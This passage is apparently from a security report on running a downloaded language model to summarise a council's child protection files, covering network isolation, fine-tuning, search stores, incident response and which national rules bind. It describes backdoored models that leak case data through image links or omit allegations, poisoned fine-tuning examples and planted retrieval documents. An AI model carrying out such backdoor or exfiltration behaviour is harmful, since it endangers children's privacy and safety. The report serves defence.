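The council could put the system on two rented servers in the data centre that hosts its case-management system. One would run the interface and the filters, and the other would run the inference server on a dedicated GPU. A small third machine would store the logs under a different administrator's account.

In R26, ANSSI recommends documenting and approving every connection, filtering and encrypting it, and checking both who is connecting and what they may do. The council would need seven connections:

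| Who starts the connection | To what | What it may be used for |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker's browser | Interface | To log in, choose a file and receive the summary |
| Interface | The council's login service | To confirm the caseworker's identity |
| Interface | Case-management system | To read the chosen file, with the caseworker's own access rights |
| Interface | Inference server | To send the filtered file and receive the summary |
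| Interface | Log server | To add entries, but not to change or delete them |
| Log server | Inference server | To collect error messages and login records |
| Administrator's workstation | Interface, inference server and log server | To install approved models, updates and settings |

The firewalls would block everything else, including any connection started by the inference server. That server would have no route to the internet, no password for the case-management system and no way to contact a caseworker except by responding to requests from the interface.

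The third connection needs particular care. Giving the interface one account that can open every case file would be easier, but a caseworker might then trick it into fetching a file they have no right to see. The Five Eyes agencies call this a "confused deputy", because a trusted program uses its own powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. If the interface instead uses the caseworker's own access rights, the case-management system can refuse the request as usual.

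The deployment guidance recommends multi-factor authentication and giving administrators a separate workstation that they don't use for email. It also recommends being able to disconnect all incoming connections in a major incident, which the council could do by blocking the first connection in the table.

### What this layout can and cannot stop

If the model has an undetected backdoor and a letter containing the trigger arrives, the model's response depends on what the attacker trained it to do.

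| What the model tries to do | What limits the harm | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Send the case file to the attacker | The inference server has no internet connection | The summary contains a link, and the caseworker opens it |
| Change or delete records | The interface can only read from the case-management system | The caseworker copies a false summary into the record |
| Read another family's file | The interface sends one file at a time | A bug in the inference server mixes up two requests |
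| Keep the server busy with endless text | The interface stops any summary that is too long or takes too long | Caseworkers wait a little longer |
| Leave out an allegation | Nothing in the layout | The caseworker never learns of it |

A link can leak information even if nobody clicks on it, because some chat interfaces automatically display any image the model links to. A poisoned model could link to an image on the attacker's website and include a child's name in the address. The caseworker's browser would request the image and so send the name to the attacker, even though the inference server was cut off from the internet. The interface should therefore show summaries as plain text and reject any that contain a web address that isn't in the case file.

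These measures work even if nobody knows what the trigger is, so they are more dependable than the detectors available for a model of this size. They would also limit the damage from an attack like the one on Ollama. An outsider could not reach the inference server, and an intruder already on the council's network would first have to get past the interface or an administrator's account.

An omitted allegation is different because the model does only what the system permits. It receives one file and returns a short text to a caseworker who is allowed to read it. The filters have nothing to block, and the logs record a normal request, as they would if a sound model had made an ordinary error.

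Spot checks would help only a little. Suppose the council summarises 20,000 files a year, staff compare 1,000 randomly chosen summaries with the originals, and a backdoor affects ten files. There is about a 40% chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten, and the person checking would still have to notice what was missing.

The interface could make omissions easier to notice. In their guidance on agents, the Five Eyes agencies recommend requiring references for the main points of an answer. If the model gave a page number for each statement, the interface could list the pages the summary did not cite, and the caseworker could read those first. A poisoned model might cite a page and still misreport it, so on child protection files the caseworker should also read the cited pages before making a decision.

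## Protecting fine-tuning data, document stores and later versions

Checks on the original download can't reveal problems introduced after the council approves a model. The council might later fine-tune the model on tampered examples, connect it to a document collection that contains planted text, or replace it with an untested version.

### The joint data guidance of May 2025

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is the agencies' fullest advice on protecting data. It came out on 22 May 2025, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The NSA's AI centre wrote it with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Canada is the only Five Eyes country whose agency did not co-write it. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI systems in their daily work and covers three areas of risk.

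The data supply chain is the route other people's data takes to reach a model. Some large training sets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired address on the list can change what later users download. The agencies say this can cost as little as $60. An attacker can also add false text to Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, which preserves the text even if an editor soon corrects the page. The council won't be collecting data on this scale, but the developer of its model probably did.

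The agencies' section on maliciously modified data covers poisoned examples and false descriptions of a dataset, as well as some accidental faults, such as duplicates and unrepresentative samples.

Data drift means that a model's inputs gradually stop resembling its training data. For instance, if the council introduced a new assessment form, the summaries might get worse even though nobody had changed the model.

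The guidance also lists ten general measures that an organisation can apply to its own fine-tuning examples, test files and documents, even if it did not train the base model.

| Measure | How it works | What the council could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources and provenance records | A signed log, which people can add to but not edit, shows where data came from and who changed it | Record the case, author and date of every example |
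| Integrity checks | A checksum reveals any change in storage or transit | Check the finished set again just before training |
| Digital signatures | Whoever changes the data signs the new version | Have the person who prepares the examples sign them |
| Trusted infrastructure | An isolated system protects data during processing | Fine-tune on a separate server with no internet connection |
| Classification and access control | The data's sensitivity determines who may open it, and outputs get the same level as inputs | Protect examples and summaries like case files |
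| Encryption | Only someone with the key can read the data | Encrypt the examples on disk and in transit |
| Secure storage | Certified devices handle the encryption | Ask the data centre which certified storage it offers |
| Privacy techniques | Masking replaces real details with realistic invented ones | Replace names, addresses and dates of birth |
| Secure deletion | Overwriting the data, or destroying its key, makes it unreadable | Erase the training server afterwards |
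| Repeated risk assessments | Staff look for new risks as the system changes | Review the system whenever it gets a new source of data |

The advice about the base model is harder to follow. The agencies want its developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material, and advise caution if the developer doesn't. The council can't demand a certificate without a contract. Even a certificate would cover only the compromises the developer knew about, and the agencies call filtering training data from the web "a best-effort endeavor". The council can record in its register that it has no certificate, along with what the developer has published about its filtering.

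### Poisoned fine-tuning examples

Suppose the council wants summaries in its own style and fine-tunes the model on 5,000 past summaries, each paired with its case file. Anyone who can edit those examples then has a way to change the model.

An attacker may not need to edit many examples. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, and the poisoned models' scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed. They also cite 2023 work by Wan and colleagues, in which 100 poisoned examples, the equivalent of 2% of the council's set, were enough to give chosen words and phrases negative associations.

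These results cast doubt on one measure in the joint data guidance from the NSA and its partners, which suggests adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. The council would do better to look for the poisoned examples than to add more clean ones.

The agencies also recommend software that detects unusual data, but, like output monitoring, it would probably miss a fluent summary that omits an allegation. People can check 5,000 examples much more easily than trillions of tokens. If 100 of the 5,000 were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would include at least one about 87% of the time, though the reviewer would still have to spot the omission.

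If the reviewer finds a bad summary, the council can use the provenance record to check everything else the same person wrote. This also helps with honest mistakes, because a caseworker who habitually leaves out certain allegations can teach the model to do the same.

The council should also leave out summaries that the model wrote. BSI warns that a bias can become more entrenched each time a model is trained on AI-written text.

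If the council gets examples from a contractor or another council, it should quarantine them before using them. The Australian Signals Directorate added this advice to the joint supply-chain guidance in March 2026. Organisations should keep outside data on a dedicated, isolated system, scan it automatically for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and move it to internal systems only after it passes. Quarantine protects well against documents that carry malware. A false but well-written summary could pass the scan, so a caseworker should read some of the examples before they leave quarantine.

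### What a fine-tuned model can reveal

ANSSI warns that a model is as sensitive as the data used to train and retrain it, because it may "regurgitate" text close to that data. ANSSI therefore advises organisations to assume that anyone who can use a trained model might be able to extract its training data.

In R18, ANSSI strongly recommends training a model only on data that its users may legitimately see. This is a problem for the council, because each caseworker may open only some of the 5,000 files. Once a model has learned facts from those files, nobody can set access rights on the facts the way a case-management system does on the files.

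ANSSI suggests anonymising the data or generating artificial examples from it. The council could replace every name, address and date with an invented one, using the same replacements in the file and its summary. If it uses a language model to write artificial examples, the model should run on the council's own servers, because ANSSI's ban on putting sensitive data into public AI tools applies here too. Neither method is completely safe, since an unusual sequence of events could identify a family in a small town even without real names. The council should therefore still treat the fine-tuned weights as confidential.

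A tampered base model makes leaks of fine-tuning data much more likely. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to repeat queries from their training data when given a secret instruction. They then fine-tuned the models on new data, as an unsuspecting customer would, and the instruction revealed queries from that data too. In realistic conditions, they recovered up to 76.3% of a set of 5,000 queries word for word. The models had between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones tended to leak more.

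In the council's examples, the query would contain the case file. The experiments used much shorter texts, so an attacker might not recover a whole file exactly, but leaking even one paragraph about a child would be harmful. One test recovered 9% of the fine-tuning queries even from an untampered model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 40% from the tampered version.

The attack depends on a training setting that the council can change. By default, some fine-tuning software, including Hugging Face's widely used TRL, trains a model to predict the query as well as the answer, which makes it memorise the query. The council should set the software to train the model to predict only the summaries. The model could still memorise those, so masking is still necessary.

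Zhang and colleagues found no other satisfactory defence. Training for longer could increase the leak, and adding noise to protect privacy often made the model much less useful. Testers could sometimes expose the backdoor with an instruction similar to the secret one, but not if the attacker had chosen a meaningless phrase. The attack requires the attacker to question the fine-tuned model. The council's summariser has no box for questions and cannot be reached from the internet, so an outsider would find the attack very hard to carry out unless the council shared the weights.

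The council should first check whether it needs to fine-tune. Putting two or three invented examples in the model's fixed instruction might produce the right style without any of these risks.

### Planted documents in a search store

A model can also use documents that played no part in its training. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Suppose the council adds a tool that answers caseworkers' questions from its procedures:

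1. Software divides the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It converts the caseworker's question in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar numbers.
3. It gives those passages to the model along with the question, and the model writes an answer from them.

An attacker can plant a document without touching the model. *TRIS* (2026) describes a planted text with two parts, one that makes the search software select it and one that contains the false answer. The first part can repeat the expected question, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the software works.

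In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), five planted texts per question produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time, even in a collection of millions of texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used only one planted text per question and still manipulated the answers effectively. The attacker must choose the target questions in advance, but many of a council's questions are easy to guess. A false passage about how soon to visit after a report of violence could delay an urgent visit. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that planted content can persist across queries and sessions, so the passage could affect several caseworkers.

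Filters that examine only a document's wording are a weak defence because, as *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out, the attacker controls the wording and can make it fluent, relevant and plausible. The attacker has less control over who may add documents, so the council should let only a few named staff edit the procedures store, have them sign each addition, and keep letters from the public out of it. The tool should also show which document each answer came from, so that a caseworker can open it.

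The expired-address attack on training data could also work against the document store. If the store regularly collected advice from a charity's website and the charity let its web address lapse, the address's new owner could supply false advice. The council should save an approved copy of each page and review any change before adding it.

Planted text can also contain an instruction for the model, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list among the effects of poisoned data. The filters that check letters in case files should therefore also check documents in the store.

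Despite these risks, a document store is often a better place for information than the model's weights. The council can delete a bad document at once, whereas removing the effects of a bad training example usually means training again. ANSSI also notes that an organisation can manage access rights on additional documents if its storage software supports them. If the council ever made case files searchable, the software would have to check the caseworker's rights before retrieving a passage.

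### New versions and the register of approved models

Only the council can update or withdraw its copy of the weights, and the developer may not know that the council has one. The council therefore has to follow the developer's announcements and the national agency's warnings, and one of its four IT staff should check them every week.

Changes to the fixed instruction, the template, the compression or the inference server can also affect the summaries, even if the weights stay the same. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends keeping models, settings, code, data and tests under version control, which records every change and restricts who can make one. Ordinary version-control software handles 64 GB files poorly, so the council could store the weights separately and record their checksums with the settings. It should then give each tested combination its own version number.

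The register should show what each version was made from. After fine-tuning, the council's might look like this:

| Version | Made from | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The developer's 64 GB release | Source for the council's own versions | Approved |
| B | A, compressed | Summaries until the council fine-tuned the model | Retired, kept as a fallback |
| C | A, fine-tuned on 5,000 masked examples and compressed | All summaries now | In use |
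| D | An unrelated developer's model | Second summaries of child protection files | Approved |

The council should run a full evaluation before putting a new version into use, as the deployment guidance recommends. It can run its 3,000 tests over a weekend. Small differences may be due to chance. If the old version missed 40 of 2,000 facts and the new one missed 60, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, assuming each fact was an independent test. The council should look at which facts each version missed as well as how many, because ten omitted allegations matter more than 20 omitted telephone numbers.

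In R21, ANSSI strongly recommends against retraining a model in production and advises organisations to avoid continuous learning, in which a model learns from incoming data as people use it. If the summariser learned from caseworkers' corrections every night, a malicious or mistaken caseworker could gradually change it, and the council's last tests would have been run on an earlier version. Instead, the council can collect corrections, review them and use them in a later round of training in the separate environment. ANSSI suggests retraining on a fixed schedule, when performance falls below a set level, when the data becomes outdated, or on request. It counts retraining as a privileged operation, so somebody has to approve it.

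The council also needs to watch for changes between versions. The NSA and its partners write that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable starting point, but a new assessment form could make the summaries worse overnight, and a patient attacker could add false documents over several months. When the summaries change, the council should first check its register and provenance records to see what else changed at the same time.

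### When the base model turns out to be compromised

A few months after the fine-tuning, the council receives a notice that somebody tampered with its base model. The right response depends on when the tampering happened. If an intruder replaced the files on the hub for a week, the council can compare its checksums with the developer's and may find that its copy is genuine. If the intruder altered the weights before the developer published them, checksums would not help, and the tampering would affect versions A, B and C.

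The notice may be incomplete. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) notes that Hugging Face's assurance about its public models after the July 2026 break-in rested on initial findings. The council should confirm any notice on the developer's own website and keep checking for updates.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend an incident response plan for the AI supply chain. *Defending AI Systems*, by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises organisations to list their AI assets and set up response teams before an incident. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes a sample playbook for detecting poisoned training data. For a council with four IT staff, a two-page plan with names and telephone numbers would be a good start.

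| When | What the council does |
|---|---|
| First hour | Confirms the notice, finds every affected version in the register and switches off the summariser; caseworkers go back to reading files in full |
| First day | Saves the logs and a sealed copy of the affected weights, blocks their installation, and contacts the national cybersecurity agency and its own data protection officer |
| First week | Finds out who used the affected versions and starts rechecking past summaries |
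| Before restarting | Checks and tests a corrected release or another model, and repeats any fine-tuning from the clean weights |
| Afterwards | Erases the remaining copies and records what happened |

Going back to version B, the usual response to a bad update, would not help because B came from the same base model. Version D is unaffected, but the council approved it only for second summaries and would have to test it before using it for the main task.

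More fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that still worked about 40% of the time after clean fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The model scored 91.55% accuracy on that task, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. *Inherited Weights* (2026) also says that a fine-tuned model can inherit backdoors from its base, even if it has a new name. The council therefore has to start again from clean weights. This will be quick if it has kept the masked examples and training settings, although data protection rules may limit how long it can keep the examples.

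The council also has to consider whether the tampering exposed any case files. A leak like the one in Zhang and colleagues' experiments is unlikely if the council kept version C on its own servers and nobody outside could query it. If it gave a copy to a neighbouring council, that council needs to switch its copy off too, so the register should list every recipient.

Checking past summaries may take the most work. If the affected versions summarised 10,000 files and rereading each file took 20 minutes, the council would need more than 3,300 hours of staff time. At 30 seconds per file, version D could summarise them all again in about three and a half days, and the council could compare the new summaries with those in its logs. Meanwhile, caseworkers should reread the child protection files, starting with those where somebody closed the case or decided against a visit after reading only the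 summary.

When the investigation is over, the council should erase the affected weights from its servers and backups, apart from any sealed copy it needs as evidence. The UK government added a principle on the end of a system's life to its AI security code, which covers decommissioning models and transferring models or training data to a new owner. The council should mark versions A, B and C as withdrawn in the register but keep their entries, so that nobody finds an old copy and installs it again.

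## Which advice is binding and what an auditor can ask for

Most of the agencies' advice on downloaded models is voluntary. The binding rules apply mostly to national government departments, so a city council could ignore nearly all of the advice without breaking a cybersecurity law.

Advice is binding when a law, government order or contract requires someone to follow it. The joint supply-chain guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners has no such backing. It leaves organisations to decide which measures to prioritise, based on their own risk assessment.

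Data protection law is binding in the EU and the UK, and it applies to the council's case files whichever model processes them. It requires security that suits the risk, and an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to be high-risk. The agencies' advice is voluntary, but a regulator investigating a leak might well use it to judge whether the council's security was good enough.

### France

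ANSSI presents its guide as recommendations and tells IT managers to check them against their own systems first. But it also writes that French public administration "must" apply rule R9 of "Cloud au centre", a government circular. ANSSI's guide also has an R9, which bans critical automatic actions, so an auditor should always specify which R9 they mean.

The prime minister sent the circular to ministers in 2021 and revised it in 2023. It makes the cloud the default for state IT projects. Under R9, a state body that puts particularly sensitive data in a commercial cloud must use a service that has SecNumCloud or an equivalent European qualification and is protected from access by authorities outside the EU. Ministers do not run city councils, so the circular does not bind a council directly, and SecNumCloud is only an ANSSI recommendation for councils.

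SecNumCloud qualification applies to a particular service, so a hosting provider may have qualified its ordinary virtual machines but not its GPU servers. The council should check that the service on its invoice is the one named on the certificate. The qualification does not cover the model that a customer installs.

### Germany

IT-Grundschutz, BSI's general method for securing an organisation, consists of modules with requirements for things like servers, buildings and contractors. Federal authorities must follow it, while a city council's obligations depend on state law and its own policies. The 2023 edition has no module for AI models, but an auditor could reasonably apply its requirements for buying, testing and approving software to them.

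Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes the C5 criteria for cloud services as voluntary criteria, but the German social code makes them compulsory in health care. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5)* calls the April 2026 edition non-binding, while heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports that many providers need to meet C5 by law. According to Rödl & Partner (2025), health care has needed a Type 2 attestation since July 2025. For this, an auditor checks that the measures worked over a period, whereas a Type 1 attestation covers a single date.

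That law probably does not cover child protection files, but the council can ask for a Type 2 report in its hosting contract. The report may still use the 2020 criteria, since the new ones are mandatory only for assessment periods starting on or after 1 June 2027, according to KPMG's *Minimum requirements for security of cloud services*.

BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) adds criteria for AI services to C5, covering subjects such as robustness, data quality, explainability and bias. It would be useful if the council bought a service from a provider, even one that ran an open-weight model, but it does not fit a council that installs a model for its own staff. It also predates the widespread use of generative AI.

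BSI's 2025 criteria for generative AI in the federal administration are closer to the council's project. *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), by the security consultancy usd, describes them as a non-binding guide that covers a system from development to decommissioning, including risk analysis, documentation and regular reviews. usd considers them detailed enough for audits but says they set no thresholds or test methods, so the council and its auditor would have to agree, for example, how many missed allegations count as a failure. usd sells such audits, so it has an interest in recommending them.

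### Australia

Australia has the most specific controls on AI models, in its Information Security Manual (ISM). Each control has a number and a revision date, which makes it easy to cite in an audit. The September 2026 edition of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026), the ISM chapter that covers AI, includes these:

| Control | What it requires | What it would mean for the council |
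|---|---|---|
| ISM-2072 | Store models in a format that cannot execute code | Use safetensors |
| ISM-2086 | Verify the source and integrity of models, structures and weights | Compare checksums with the developer's |
| ISM-2087 | Verify the source and integrity of training data | Possible for its own fine-tuning examples, but not for the base model |
| ISM-2084 | Document the model's characteristics, uses and risks | Keep the developer's model card and describe the whole system |
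| ISM-2090 | Limit the rate of requests | Cap the number of summaries per account |
| ISM-2103 | Get data owners' informed consent before training on the organisation's data | Record who agreed to the use of past case files |
| ISM-2123 | Delete prompts and outputs when someone removes a chat session | Mark as not applicable, because the summariser has no chat sessions |

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) added the control on file formats in September 2025, then added ISM-2086 and ISM-2087 in December.

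ISM-2086 clearly covers a downloaded model, although it does not use the term "open-weight". It gives an auditor little guidance on what counts as verification. The paragraph introducing it is about leaks of sensitive data and may be there by mistake, since nearly the same text introduces a later control on filtering outputs.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026) says organisations are legally required to follow the ISM only if legislation or a lawful direction compels them to. For federal bodies, the requirement comes from the Protective Security Policy Framework. The government issued the latest version on 1 July 2026, according to the Australian Government's *PSPF Annual Release* (2026). Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* says its requirements are mandatory for non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which means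 most federal departments and agencies. A city council is not one of these, but it might still have to follow the ISM under state rules or a contract that gives it federal information.

The ISM's approval process would suit a council anywhere. After an assessment, a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and can approve a system with restrictions or an expiry date. The council's chief executive could approve the summariser for one year and exclude child protection files until the tests are complete. The Australian Signals Directorate's *March 2026 changes* (2026) added a principle that the board or executive committee is accountable for the organisation's AI, so the four IT staff should not have to accept the risk alone.

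### The United Kingdom and the European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and has 13 principles. Many of its provisions use "shall", which the code defines as a requirement for following it. The council therefore breaks no law by ignoring these provisions, but it should not claim to follow the code unless it meets them.

The code expressly covers open-source models, and its definitions apply to all AI models. It assigns duties by role. The council would be a "system operator" because it runs a model on its own infrastructure, and also a "developer" because it builds the summariser. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) gives a similar example of a software company that picks an open-access model, trains it further and hosts a fraud detection system.

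Three supply-chain provisions are particularly relevant to downloaded models. An operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and share the document with users. Operators have to repeat evaluations of any released model they intend to use, rather than rely on the developer's published scores. They also have to tell users before they update a model.

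In December 2025, the European standards body ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, a standard based on the code. It keeps the 13 principles and nearly the same wording, but gives each provision a longer number. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard. That deadline did not oblige councils or companies to follow the standard.

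The council could use a contract to require a contractor that maintains the summariser to meet provision 5.2.3-3 of the standard, on repeating evaluations, and to hand over the results. Without a contract, it could not hold the model's developer to the standard, which also requires developers to publish checksums for the components they release.

ETSI also points out that an operator may be a "deployer" under the EU's binding AI Act, and may become a "provider" if it changes the system. A French or German council should therefore get legal advice before it fine-tunes a model. Meeting ETSI's standard or BSI's criteria does not by itself show that the council complies with the Act.

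ETSI (2026) has since published a method for continuous assessment, arguing that audits on a single date are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing. The council's server software and the threats to it will change more often than its model, so the council could have a full audit for each new model and a shorter one every year.

### Canada

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's list of ten actions and the joint guidance it signed are advice. Federal departments must follow the policies of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for government administration. Those policies include its security policy and its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires an impact assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. The directive implicitly covers downloaded models because it applies wherever a model came from. It does not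 bind cities, though a council could use its impact assessment as a template.

| Rule or scheme | Who has to follow it | Does it cover downloaded models? |
|---|---|---|
| France: "Cloud au centre", rule R9 | State administration | No, only hosting |
| France: ANSSI's guide | Nobody, unless a contract or policy requires it | By implication, as models trained by third parties |
| Germany: IT-Grundschutz | Federal authorities, and others where state law or a contract requires it | By implication, as software |
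| Germany: C5 | Cloud providers where a law or contract requires it | No, only hosting |
| Germany: AIC4 | AI service providers where a contract requires it | By implication, if the service uses one |
| Germany: criteria for generative AI | Nobody | By implication, as part of the system |
| Australia: ISM | Federal bodies, through the security policy framework | Yes, by naming models and weights |
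| UK code and European standard | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Yes, by naming open-source models |
| Canada: Treasury Board directive | Federal departments | By implication |
| Joint supply-chain guidance | Nobody | Yes, as pre-trained models |

### What an auditor could ask the council for

The auditor's powers depend on who ordered the audit, but the council can agree to be audited on whether it follows voluntary advice. It should choose an auditor who did not select the model or set up the server, such as its internal auditor or an IT specialist from a neighbouring council. For the technical tests, a French council could hire a firm with ANSSI's PASSI qualification.

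In the table, R numbers refer to ANSSI's guide, ISM numbers to the Australian manual, and numbers beginning with 5 to the European standard.

| Duty | Reference | Document or test | Person responsible | Sign that it was done only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the effect on families' privacy | Data protection law | Impact assessment | Head of children's services, advised by the data protection officer | It describes a chatbot and never mentions case files |
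| Analyse the security risks | R2 | Dated risk analysis | IT manager | Its date is later than the server contract's |
| Choose a suitable host | R14 | Certificate or attestation, and the invoice | IT manager | The certificate is for a different service |
| Check outside components | 5.1.2-4 | Register entry with the reasons for choosing the model | IT manager | The reasons would fit any model |
| Verify the weights | ISM-2086 | New checksum of the files on the live server | Server administrator | The "official" checksum came from the council's own copy |
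| Refuse unsafe formats | R6, ISM-2072 | List of files and loading settings on the server | Server administrator | The policy bans pickle, but the server allows custom code |
| Test the summaries | 5.2.3-3 | Test files, results and reviewed failures | Casework manager | The results are for the uncompressed model, but caseworkers use the compressed one |
| Restrict connections | R26 | Attempt to reach the internet from the inference server | Network administrator | The diagram shows seven connections, but the firewall allows more |
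| Restrict access to files | ISM-2093 | Request for a forbidden file from a test account | Case-management administrator | The interface uses one account that can open everything |
| Install updates | 5.4.1-1 | Installed versions compared with current ones | Named administrator and deputy | The deputy has never installed an update |
| Keep and read logs | R29, 5.4.2-2 | Full record of one summary, chosen by the auditor | Log administrator | Nobody has looked at an alert since the launch |
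| Control fine-tuning data | ISM-2087, ISM-2103 | Provenance record and 20 random examples | Person who prepared the examples | One person approved all 5,000 examples on the same afternoon |
| Control the document store | R4 | Signed approval for five documents in the store | Procedures editor | Former employees can still add documents |
| Track versions | 5.2.1-2 | Register compared with the model that is running | IT manager | The running model is not in the register |
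| Prepare for incidents and failures | 5.2.2-5, R15 | Notes from the last exercise, including a day without the tool | IT manager | The plan's telephone numbers do not work |
| Explain the tool's limits | 5.3.1-2.1 | Guidance, and short interviews with three caseworkers | Casework manager | The caseworkers have never seen the guidance |
| Delete withdrawn models | 5.5.1-2 | Deletion record and a search of the backups | Server administrator | Someone can still install the old version |
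| Accept the remaining risk | ISM approval process | Signed approval with its conditions and expiry date | Chief executive | The signature is older than the test results |

Many of these checks are quick. Computing a checksum for 64 GB takes a few minutes, and trying to reach the internet takes seconds. If the auditor has only a day, these live tests are more useful than reading policies, because a council can write a good policy without changing any settings. The interviews are also useful because only caseworkers can say whether they still read the original files.

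When a document is missing, someone may still have done the work. With only four IT staff, the council may have checked a download carefully and forgotten to write it down. The auditor can ask the administrator to repeat the check and, if it succeeds, record a paperwork problem.

### How far organisations follow the advice

No published study or audit appears to measure how many organisations follow the agencies' advice on downloaded models. The closest figures cover government security in general. GovTech Review's *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed* (2026) reports that 92% of Australian federal entities were rated overall as complying effectively with the security policy framework in 2024–25. The figure for technology security was 79%. That reporting year ended before the controls on file formats and model weights existed, so these figures do not measure compliance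 with them.

*Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung* (Wachsmann, Goldacker and colleagues, 2025) assessed how much language-model projects in Germany's federal administration depend on outside suppliers, but did not assess whether anyone checked the model files.

The British evidence is opinion from a consultation, in which 80% of respondents supported the government's plan for a voluntary code and a global standard. But the UK government's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* records concerns that the market might lack the skills to put the code into practice. If so, a small council may have trouble finding an auditor who can run the tests on the model itself.
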